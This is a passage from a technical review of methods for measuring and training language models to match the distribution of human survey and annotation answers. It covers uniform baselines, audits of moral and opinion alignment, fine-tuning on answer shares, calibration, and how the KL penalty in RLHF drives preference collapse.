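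Hu and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks and found that stated percentages were consistently better than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. They used token probabilities for base models, which have had no such training. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

In *Speak vs. Know*, from October 2026, Liu and colleagues question what stated percentages measure. They call the token probabilities a model's behaviour distribution and the stated percentages its knowledge distribution. They asked three models to answer the World Values Survey as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the two distributions had different top answers. The top answers were about equally accurate, but the stated percentages were closer to the human answers overall because their spread was more similar. Without a country in the prompt, the normalised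 entropy of the stated percentages was 0.83 to 0.87, fairly close to the human figure of 0.77, while that of the token probabilities was 0.17 to 0.51.

One compromise is to take a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised the rate at which the top answer agreed with the model's behaviour from 71.6% to 95.6%. The average total variation distance from the human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

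Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the purpose. If people will receive the model's answers directly, a score based on stated percentages can describe answers they will never see. Someone simulating a survey doesn't have this problem, because they can use an ordinary random number generator to draw answers according to the stated percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest. For them, the weighted average would only reduce accuracy.

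A model's outputs also depend on its role. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions on which people are divided. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but tended to take sides when they judged other answers or debated. A distribution measured in one role may therefore not reflect how the model behaves in another.

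### Good scores for flat distributions

In the newspaper example, model U scores better than model A on every measure, although it gives the same answer to every question about every group. Its forward KL from a group is log K − H(P), so it depends only on the group's entropy. This divergence is smallest when the group is evenly divided and grows as its members agree more.

The same effect explains much of Mongolia's surprisingly high place in the ranking by Liu and colleagues. The table compares the Wasserstein-based alignment scores of a uniform guess and of three models' stated percentages. The last column shows what share of the gap between the uniform guess's score and a perfect score of 1 the models closed.

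| Country | Uniform guess | Three models | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.875–0.888 | 9–18% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767–0.783 | 7–13% |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892–0.906 | 46–53% |

Mongolia's raw score is close to that of the United States and far ahead of Myanmar's. Relative to a uniform guess, Mongolia's score is much closer to Myanmar's, and the models' answers seem to reflect little knowledge of either country. The weighted average of behaviour and knowledge shifts the ranking in the same direction, moving Mongolia from second to tenth for one model.

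Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had already made a broader version of this criticism in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the models' token probabilities with census data on about 3.2 million people. With a sample that large, sampling error in the target is negligible.

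All the models were biased towards the answer labelled "A", especially the small ones. The researchers removed the effect of order by asking each question with the answers in many orders and averaging the results. The base models' answers then became almost uniform, whatever the question. Census respondents split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while nearly all answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers did not reflect this difference. On average, they were no closer to the answers of the US population, or of any state, than to a uniform distribution.

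Averaging over answer orders can reconcile this with the overconfident token probabilities in the other studies, because it can flatten confident predictions. A model that always chose "A" would be completely confident in any single order, but each answer would be labelled "A" equally often across all the orders, so the average would be exactly uniform. A flat average can therefore mean that the model is responding to the labels rather than the content of the answers.

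Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the models appear to best represent whichever subgroup's answers are most evenly divided, and they find the same pattern in opinion surveys from earlier research. A ranking of subgroups that follows this pattern is not evidence that a model has learned more from one group's writing than from another's. Instruction tuning weakened the pattern in the largest models they tested. The United States results in *Speak vs. Know* also suggest that later models contain some information about at least some groups.

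Hu and colleagues build the uniform baseline into their score:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U)]

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Model A scores 100 × (1 − 0.45/0.20) = −125 on the newspaper question. The formula is undefined if the group is evenly divided, because the denominator is then zero, so in practice the denominator is the average baseline for the whole dataset. The best of the 45 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. For GPT-4 in the study by Meister and colleagues, the same calculation gives 37 for its stated percentages and −52 for its token probabilities.

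### An audit of moral judgement

Russo and colleagues tested ten models on their 1,618 Reddit dilemmas. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, 32 on average, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. With only two possible verdicts, the difference between the shares is the total variation distance.

The best single models were off by 0.23 to 0.25 on average, and a panel combining the models was off by 0.22. Telling the models to answer as users of a certain age and gender did not help. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 had a larger effect, increasing the panel's gap from 0.22 to 0.29.

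The models' verdicts were close to people's when people agreed with each other. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. On many of these dilemmas, the GPT models gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large, since two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided group differ by only 0.10 on average.

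The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%. If the average in each band is near its midpoint, a uniform baseline, which flips a coin for every verdict, would be off by about 0.25 overall. That is about as good as the best single models, but the baseline would have the opposite pattern of errors, doing well on divided dilemmas and badly where people agree. The breakdown by consensus is therefore much more informative than the overall average.

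The researchers then prompted the models with sets of values that people had cited in similar dilemmas. The gap fell from 22 to 8 percentage points overall and from 31 to 5 on divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low. A model that gave each verdict with exactly the recorded human probability would still be off by about 7 points on average if it answered an evenly divided dilemma 32 times, and it would need at least 64 answers per dilemma to average 5 points. The value sets also came from people's explanations in the same dataset, so the test did not use entirely new data.

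The comparison is also limited because the models and the people read different texts. To stop models from recalling Reddit threads, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. People had judged the original posts, so some of the gap may be due to details that the rewriting changed.

### An audit of public opinion in Asia

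*Mind the Gap* uses token probabilities to compare models with weighted Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The researchers asked the questions in English and in local languages. The alignment score was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.946 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that did not mention religion, and about 0.90 for both models on questions that did.

A uniform guess already scores between 0.75 and 0.86 for the three countries in the earlier table, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. With a baseline of 0.80, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 would mean covering half the distance from the baseline to a perfect score instead of three-quarters. The uniform baseline may also differ between the two kinds of question, in which case some of the fall would come from the questions rather than the models.

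The other measures do not clearly support the finding. For GPT-4o-mini, JS was almost the same on religious questions as on others. For Gemini it was 0.018 lower, which means a slightly better match. Unlike JS, the alignment score depends on the order of the answers, so the models may have made errors of similar size on religious questions but placed the probability further along the scale. There is independent evidence of a weakness in this area, however. When Hu and colleagues asked models to simulate particular groups instead of the general population, the score fell most for groups defined by how religious they were, by 9.9 points compared with 1.2 for gender. (They had chosen questions on which groups differed strongly.)

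Asking in the local language often narrowed the gap. For Google's Gemma 3, switching from English to Sinhala reduced the JS figure for Sri Lanka from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance only from 0.49 to 0.47. For a small Llama model, the JS figure for Taiwan fell from 0.88 to 0.81, still very far from the human answers.

The paper lists an alignment score of 0.95 for the same Llama model in Taiwan. If the answers are on an ordinary scale, this score and the JS figure of 0.81 cannot describe the same questions. Even if 0.81 is a JS distance and not a divergence, at least 66% of the probability would have to move by one step or more, so the alignment score on a five-point scale could be no higher than 0.84. The 0.95 probably refers to the non-religious questions and the JS figures to the religious ones.

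### What to report with a score

For model A and the newspaper question, a trustworthy report might give a total variation of 0.45 from the answers of 100 people, a noise floor of 0.07, and a uniform baseline of 0.20. The floor should be computed from the same number of human and model answers as the score. A confidence interval is also useful, but it can't replace the floor, because resampling the questions does not remove the bias that small panels cause.

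The report should also state how the researchers obtained the distribution, including the prompt, the language, the temperature and the order of the answers. Four answers have only 24 orders, so averaging over all of them takes little compute. Reporting how much the results vary between orders would reveal whether a model tends to choose "A" regardless of which answer it labels. If the score uses stated percentages, Liu and colleagues recommend also reporting how often the answer with the highest stated percentage matches the one the model would actually give.

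Scores for subgroups need a second baseline, the shares for the whole population. In the newspaper survey, the under-30s answered (0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20). A model that gave the national shares for every group would have a total variation of 0.20 from the under-30s and only 0.05 from everyone else, even though it didn't distinguish between them. A uniform guess would be 0.10 from the under-30s. A model that simulates young people should beat both baselines before anyone concludes that it represents their views.

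## Training on a group's answer distribution

Most of the models in these audits had no training on survey answers, and naming a group in the prompt often did little to bring their answers closer to the group's. Developers can instead train a model to match the share of the group's survey respondents who chose each answer.

### One training step

In the method of Suh and colleagues, each training example combines a group with a survey question. One prompt contains the respondent's region, the South of the United States, and a question about how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from "A. Very likely" to "D. Very unlikely", plus "E. Refused". The model processes the prompt without writing a reply, and the softmax gives a probability for each of the five letters. The training program calculates the forward KL between the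 survey shares for Southerners and these probabilities. It then uses backpropagation to find how each trainable weight affects this divergence, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

For model A and the newspaper group, the gradient (the model's probabilities minus the group's shares) is (0.45, −0.20, −0.16, −0.09). If a developer could adjust the four logits directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 would change the model's distribution from (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01) to about (0.75, 0.17, 0.065, 0.015) and reduce the forward KL from 0.580 to 0.333 nats. Real training cannot adjust one question's logits separately, because they depend on weights that also determine the answers to every other question. Sharing weights makes each step less precise, but it also means training can improve answers to questions the model has never seen.

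Suh and colleagues leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each update uses the average gradient from a batch of 256 examples.

### Three possible targets

The simplest target is the group's most common answer. For the newspaper group, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the gradient for model A is (−0.15, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01). Training then raises the probability of "a great deal", although model A already gives that answer more than twice as often as the group does.

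A developer can also train on one example per respondent. Someone who answers "a great deal" contributes the same gradient as before, while someone who answers "not at all" contributes (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, −0.99). The average gradient over the group is Q − P, the same as for the third target, the full distribution. The two methods have the same expected gradient if the loss is cross-entropy, the examples appear in proportion to the weighted survey shares, and both gradients are computed at the same model weights.

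In practice the weights change after every batch, which contains only some of the respondents. For "a great deal", the gradient from one respondent has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so individual updates can be far from the average. Common optimisers such as AdamW also adjust the size of each step to the recent gradients, so noise affects the steps even if it averages out. The two methods can therefore produce somewhat different models after the same amount of training.

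Suh and colleagues compared the targets by training Llama-2-7B, an older open model. For the second method, they made 50 or 100 copies of each question and assigned answers to the copies in proportion to the shares. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers on two sets of test questions.

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
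| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies per question | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies per question | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer barely helped on OpinionQA. Training on the full distribution did best, but only slightly better than training on 100 copies of each question, with the answers divided according to the group's shares. Copying rounds each share by up to 0.01 with 50 copies and 0.005 with 100. In Suh and colleagues' results, the advantage of the full distribution is smaller than this rounding error in all four comparisons, although they argue that it is larger. The two methods may therefore be equivalent apart from rounding. The full distribution is still more practical, since one example replaces 50 or 100.

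Training on the full distribution does not necessarily make a model worse at identifying the most common answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three tasks where annotators disagree: whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what an ambiguous image shows. Training on all the annotators' labels reduced forward KL by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively, compared with training on the majority label. (They report an average reduction of 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone; the average is about 20%.) Accuracy on the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the first task and did not change significantly on the others. The models' uncertainty about each item also matched people's more closely.

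If a model can represent a group's whole answer distribution, its reverse KL is lowest when it matches that distribution exactly. Singh and colleagues argue for forward KL partly by claiming that reverse KL is lowest when a model always gives the most common answer, which is wrong for such a model.

### SubPOP

Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset to test whether a model can learn from old surveys to predict new ones. Its training set has 3,229 questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, none of which are in OpinionQA. For each question, the targets are the answer shares of 22 groups, defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. Each group contributes equally to training, whatever its size.

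They tested the trained models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances on OpinionQA for four models, all now outdated.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
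| After training | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Noise floor | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives, but the figures in the table give 32–40%. The 46% figure may come from a different calculation, since training Llama-2-7B closed about 47% of the gap between its untrained score and the noise floor.

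The noise floor of 0.031 comes from repeatedly resampling the respondents and comparing each new sample with the original. The largest model closed 27% of the gap between the uniform guess and this floor before training and 57% after it, but its distance after training was still three times the floor. The improvement did not depend on Pew's style of question, since the trained models also scored between 0.096 and 0.121 on the General Social Survey, where a uniform guess scored 0.208 and the floor was 0.033.

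A model's top answers can improve while its distribution gets worse. Modular Pluralism, one of the alternatives, is a 2024 method that combines the outputs of several models trained on text from different communities. On OpinionQA, it reduced the rate of wrong top answers from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than that of a uniform guess.

Training Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap to the noise floor for the 22 training groups and 43.1% for groups outside the training set. The improvement for age groups was about as large as for the others, even though none of the training groups was defined by age.

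These averages don't prove that the model distinguishes between groups. Many groups give similar answers, so a model that learned only the views of the American public would improve on all of them. To check, Suh and colleagues asked the model to answer as one group and compared its answers with the real answers of another. Among people, the distance between two groups' answers grows with the difference in their education. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two education groups. The untrained model did not, so training seems to have taught it something about how opinions vary with education.

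A random quarter of the training data produced 72–78% of the improvement from the full set. Gains continued up to the full set but became steadily smaller. Extrapolating the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07. This is a long extrapolation, and the data would be hard to obtain. Pew conducts about 20 waves a year, so 25 times 53 waves would take it more than 60 years. A developer would need data from many other pollsters, or a method that learns more from each survey.

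In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Suh and colleagues replaced forward KL with the Wasserstein distance as the loss. On new questions, the final Wasserstein distance was similar to that from training with KL, but the KL was higher. Training directly on the test measure therefore brought no benefit, even with whole distributions as targets. Cao and colleagues had found that it did worse than training with KL.

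Training worked less well when it started from a chat version of the model. Before training, the chat model put most of its probability on a single letter and had a distance of 0.308. Training reduced this to 0.109 on OpinionQA, close to the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, the chat model's distance was 0.148 after training, compared with 0.121 for the base model. Earlier chat training may therefore make a model less able to generalise, although this result comes from one small model.

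### Losses built from the test measure

In a broader comparison, Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 training methods on six datasets of divided human labels, covering hate speech, offensive language, misogyny, inference between sentences, moral sentiment and areas of law. They scored the results with six measures, including accuracy on the majority label, the JS score and the overlap between distributions. For most datasets, they trained both a small, older model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

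The two simplest ways of using all the labels did best. Both used cross-entropy, one with the full distribution as the target and the other with a separate example for each annotation. Each substantially beat training on the majority label in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. They also matched or beat the models trained directly on the JS or overlap score in 23 of 26 comparisons on that score.

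Training on overlap sometimes failed badly. On the Brexit dataset, one model gave a label zero probability for every test item, which Kurniawan and colleagues attribute to label imbalance. Total variation, which is 1 minus the overlap, has the same flaw here as with single answers. If most items received no votes for a label and the model cannot distinguish them from the items that did, its average total variation is lowest when it always gives that label zero probability.

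Another unsuccessful method trained on only one annotation per item, the one the model already considered most likely. This lets the model ignore annotators who disagree with it, and on several datasets the method did worse than training on the majority label. Averaging the losses over all of an item's annotations instead is equivalent to training on the full distribution of annotations.

Training Llama 3 on separate annotations worked better than training it on the full distribution for two datasets, unlike in the SubPOP experiments. One of these datasets had 100 annotations per item, so training on separate annotations needed 100 times as many examples. Training for longer on the full distribution did not remove the difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from the flexibility of seeing one annotation at a time. But the two methods have the same expected gradient,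 so the difference must come from how training proceeds, for example through noise in the updates. The default settings used for Llama 3, including the learning rate, may also have suited one method better. For most purposes, the full distribution is the sensible first choice because training on it takes much less compute.

### Improving on the training sample

A developer who has survey answers to a question may not need a language model, because the sample is already an estimate of the group's distribution. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that earlier studies often left out this baseline. They took small random samples from five large surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere, trained models on the samples, and used the full surveys as the truth. Each narrow subgroup consisted of people who gave the same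 answers to five or six background questions. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the truth.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the training sample | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was only slightly better than the sample for two models and slightly worse for the third. Depending on the survey, it was closer to the truth than the sample in 48% to 63% of subgroups, so for some surveys it did no better than chance.

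Distribution Shift Alignment, Huang and colleagues' method, uses information from other subgroups to correct this sampling error. It first fits the model to the sample shares. The formula for this stage is the reverse KL, which is infinite if nobody in a subgroup's sample gave an answer that the model considers possible, so an implementation needs to smooth the shares. The second stage considers pairs of subgroups that differ in one respect, such as left-wing and right-wing people who are otherwise alike. The method ranks the answers in each subgroup and compares them at the same rank. If the most satisfied tenth of left-wing respondents rates the government 4 and the next tenth rates it 3, while both tenths of right-wing respondents rate it 4, the shifts from left to right are 0 and +1.

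The method estimates each shift from many pairs, so the estimate is less noisy than a single small subgroup's answers. It then applies the shift to the model's distribution for one subgroup to create a target for the other. It updates only the smaller subgroup's prediction towards this target, because large subgroups already have reliable estimates.

The resulting predictions were closer to the truth than the training sample in at least 94% of subgroups. According to Huang and colleagues, a survey could reach similar accuracy with 53–69% fewer respondents. The advantage almost disappeared when the training sample was large, as expected of a method that mainly reduces sampling error.

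Shifts are useful only if they are similar across subgroups. If a university education makes left-wing people more worried about an issue and right-wing people less worried, the average shift describes neither group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes background variables are independent, but the method still worked on real surveys where these variables are correlated. More importantly, they did not compare the method with the regression models pollsters already use to share information between small groups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a language model.

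Training on other questions is most valuable for questions that nobody has asked yet, where there is no sample baseline. On new questions and new populations from the World Values Survey, the average distance for Qwen3-4B was 0.106 without training, 0.075 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.065 with Distribution Shift Alignment. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller for new populations than for new questions, probably because the shifts came from the training populations.

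*Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evi-DA, a method that addresses unfamiliar countries and topics by giving the model evidence when it answers. Evi-DA retrieves related World Values Survey questions together with the target country's answer shares. The model predicts which broad values each answer option expresses, using a scheme based on political scientist Christian Welzel's work, and then produces the country's distribution in a structured format. Training includes reinforcement learning that rewards correct value predictions, accurate distributions, valid formatting and less cultural bias. The paper reports average reductions in JS divergence of up to 44% compared with strong baselines. The retrieved answers are likely to help most where the survey covers a closely related question, and the method offers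 less for countries that have never been surveyed.

### Transfer and side effects

Jo studied what else changes when a model learns to match a distribution. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with cross-entropy on 70% of the OpinionQA questions and reserved 15% for testing. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. The small difference between these last two figures suggests that the model did not simply memorise the training answers.

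Because the split was random, most test questions had training questions on the same topic. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, using additional Pew data, and tested it on seven others. Training improved the match in all but one combination of topics. Some of the largest gains were from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the culture around technology. Some of the general improvement may have had little to do with opinions, since an overconfident model can do better on every topic just by spreading its probability more evenly.

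Jo also tested the model on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. After training on OpinionQA, the model's accuracy fell and its entropy rose in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. Jo suspects that training on answer letters made the model spread probability more evenly over letters in general. This suits questions that divide the public, but it would be a problem for a general assistant, which must also answer questions with one correct answer. The model's responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story or an opinion on the death penalty, did not change noticeably.

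A second experiment used short written answers from the game show *Family Feud* instead of letters, and the side effects were almost the reverse. MMLU accuracy improved, but about a third of the model's stories ended prematurely, and its jokes consistently lacked a punchline. These results come from one very small model, so they show that side effects can occur but not how common they are in larger models. Developers who add new weights and train only those, as Suh and colleagues did, can limit these side effects by switching the new weights off for other tasks.

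### Temperature and calibration

Changing the temperature takes much less compute than training, and sometimes it is enough. At a temperature of 3.75, model A's distribution for the newspaper question becomes about (0.43, 0.24, 0.19, 0.13), which reduces its forward KL from 0.580 to 0.012 nats. This works because A already ranks the answers correctly and is only overconfident. If the group's shares were instead (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40), no temperature would do better than a uniform guess, because temperature doesn't affect the order of the answers.

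In Jo's experiment, the best single temperature for all questions reduced the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.17. This improvement may mean little, because a very high temperature turns any model into a uniform guess, which scored 0.178 on the OpinionQA questions that Suh and colleagues used. The comparison is only rough, since Jo's set of questions was larger. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question gave 0.11, slightly better than training, but this requires knowing the true answers to every question, so it can't be used to predict them.

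A more flexible approach learns a correction from some human answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted regressions that predict the share of people who choose an answer from the probability the model gives it. For example, an answer with a model probability of 60% and a human share of 25% becomes one training example. They then rescaled the predictions for each question to sum to 1. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial systems.

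Across 15 models and three surveys, the correction improved the Wasserstein-based alignment score in 94.8% of settings, by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One to ten questions with full human distributions were often enough to fit it. Most of the gain came from settings where the researchers estimated a model's distribution very coarsely, from only five sampled answers. When models stated percentages directly, the average score for five leading models rose by only about 5 points, from 80 to 85.

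Part of the improvement may come from the high scores that flat distributions receive. On the World Values Survey, the Claude, Llama and Mistral models all had the same corrected score within each income group (82.2 for high, 80.2 for middle and 82.4 for low). Three different models are unlikely to match so exactly unless the regression's predictions did not depend on their outputs. If it predicted the same share for every answer, rescaling would produce a uniform distribution for all three. Their scores before correction were between 65 and 77, so replacing their answers with a uniform distribution would count as a large improvement.

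The correction also raised scores for some groups but lowered them for others. On a survey about science and health, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Using a single regression for all groups tends to pull predictions towards a common shape, which improves predictions that were far off but worsens those that were already close. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that fitting a separate correction for each group would probably work better, but they did not test this.

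Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, had earlier tried a method between calibration and full training. They kept the language model fixed and trained a separate, smaller network to predict a group's shares. This network receives the language model's internal representation of each question and answer, along with the group's shares on a few other questions. Unlike a regression on probabilities, it can use the content of the question, and it can adapt to a new group without further training. On average it beat the best alternatives by 7.1% for US groups and 8.4% for countries, but these tests used language models that are now long outdated.

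The weighted average that Liu and colleagues propose has a different purpose from calibration, though it may look similar. Its loss uses only the model's stated percentages and top answer, with no human answers, so nothing in it pulls the result towards a group's real shares.

### Mixing demographic perspectives

All the methods so far require some survey answers, at least to choose a temperature. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do without them in *Demographic Pluralism*. Their method always divides a country's people by age and gender, and a language model decides for each question whether education, religion or ethnicity is also relevant. The method combines these traits into groups using public population statistics, and the model removes implausible combinations. The model then writes a persona and several perspectives for each group. A second model answers the question from each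 perspective, and the method averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA and on a subset about health and the environment. Its JS distance from the human answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism. They also compared the method with the fine-tuning of Cao and colleagues, which used real answer shares for about a third of the questions. The table shows the JS distance on questions not used for training.

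| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Fine-tuning on answer shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic perspectives | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

The mixture did better on three of the four models, but a fine-tuned model had the lowest distance in the table. Fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B further from the human answers than a simple prompt did. Successful training on answer shares should not do this, so either the training run or the method of reading the probabilities probably failed for that model. Wu and colleagues read the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates any model's preference for its top answer. This matters less for their own method, because averaging over many perspectives restores some of the spread. The comparison shows that fine-tuning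 can go badly wrong without careful tuning, whereas the mixture gave similar results on all four models.

In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance for individual demographic groups from 0.381 to 0.267 and improved the country averages. Less reassuringly, giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated population. Population weights would give the right national distribution if the predictions for each group were accurate and the population estimates correct. Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, which helps explain the result. The population estimates are also rough, because they assume that traits such as age and religion are independent.

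## The KL penalty in preference training

Most developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on people's choices between two answers. They seldom train on survey shares. People disagree about these choices too, so the data contain information about how a group divides. The KL penalty for moving away from the reference model largely determines how much of that division survives training.

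### From pairwise choices to a reward

The reward model assigns a number r(k) to each possible answer k. The usual formula for linking rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

Share preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If 60% of a group prefers answer 1, the difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Because the log loss is strictly proper, a reward model trained with it on enough individual choices can recover the 60/40 split.

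The minority's view can disappear when the developer trains the language model on these rewards. If the objective contains only the expected reward, the best model always gives the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a group split 51/49 would then produce a model that never expresses the view of the 49%. A better reward model would not help. Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that any probability on another answer lowers the expected reward, even if the rewards capture people's preferences perfectly.

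With the KL penalty, and with Q₀ for the reference model's probabilities, the objective is

Σ Q(k) r(k) − β KL(Q‖Q₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026. It is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, which can lead to nonsensical text.

### The implicit target

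Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms turns the objective into

−β Σ Q(k) log [Q(k) / (Q₀(k) exp(r(k)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the values Q₀(k) exp(r(k)/β) do not sum to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let T(k) = Q₀(k) exp(r(k)/β) / Z. The objective is then

β log Z − β KL(Q‖T)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximising the objective means minimising the reverse KL from T. The optimum is Q = T. Korbak interprets this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and T is the posterior.

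T is generally different from the group's distribution P. With two answers and an accurate reward model, exp(r₁ − r₂) equals the group's odds, P(1)/P(2), so

T(1)/T(2) = [Q₀(1)/Q₀(2)] × [P(1)/P(2)]^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the group's odds to the power 1/β and multiplies them by the reference model's odds. The table shows the resulting output for a group split 60/40.

| Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
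|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 61/39 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 80/20 | 81/19 | 86/14 | 99.6/0.4 |
| 20/80 | 21/79 | 27/73 | 94/6 |

Only a uniform reference model with β = 1 reproduces the group's judgements. In the second row, the reference model already matches them, and preference training moves it away. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the forward KL from the group rises from 0.020 nats before training to 0.966 after it, even though training reaches its optimum exactly.

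Other combinations can match the group on a single question. With a 55/45 reference model, for example, a β of about 2 gives 60/40. But the right β differs from question to question, and no β works for the 80/20 reference model, which already overstates the majority before training.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, if a group is split 80/20, the optimal model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. The same optimum applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Real training usually stops before the optimum, and rescaling the rewards changes the effective β, so these figures show that training favours the majority answer but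 not how often a particular chatbot will give it.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the gap between T and the group's preferences an algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. Its extreme form is preference collapse, in which a view that many people hold almost vanishes from the model's output.

A small β is one cause of collapse. Xiao and colleagues concentrate on another, a reference model that gives an answer almost no probability. If 80% of a group prefers an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1%, training with β = 1 raises that probability only to 0.4%, so collapse can affect a majority's preference as well as a minority's.

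To see how often reference models are this lopsided, they sampled two responses to each prompt from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. The reference model often assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

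This makes the finding weaker evidence about opinions, because many different texts can express the same view. A model can give each text a tiny probability and still express the view often.

Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias toward the reference model. Xiao and colleagues show this by solving for the optimum, which still contains the reference model's probabilities as a factor. The bias is easier to see when a group is evenly split between two answers. Both answers then have the same reward, so the optimal model copies the reference model, whichever divergence the penalty uses.

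They add that other f-divergences are worse in one respect, because they fail to match the group even with a uniform reference model and β = 1. But the mismatch can be tiny. With the forward KL, KL(Q₀‖Q), as the penalty, the output is 59.8/40.2 instead of 60/40. At smaller β, the forward KL preserves far more of the minority than the usual penalty does. At β = 0.1 the output is 89/11 instead of 98/2, and at β = 0.01 the minority answer keeps a 1.2% probability instead of less than one in a hundred quadrillion. The choice of divergence therefore affects how severe the collapse is, but none guarantees a match. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses how reasoning models settle on a single strategy, likewise argues that neither direction of KL prevents collapse, and that large rewards can overwhelm the forward KL.

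### Replacing the penalty with entropy

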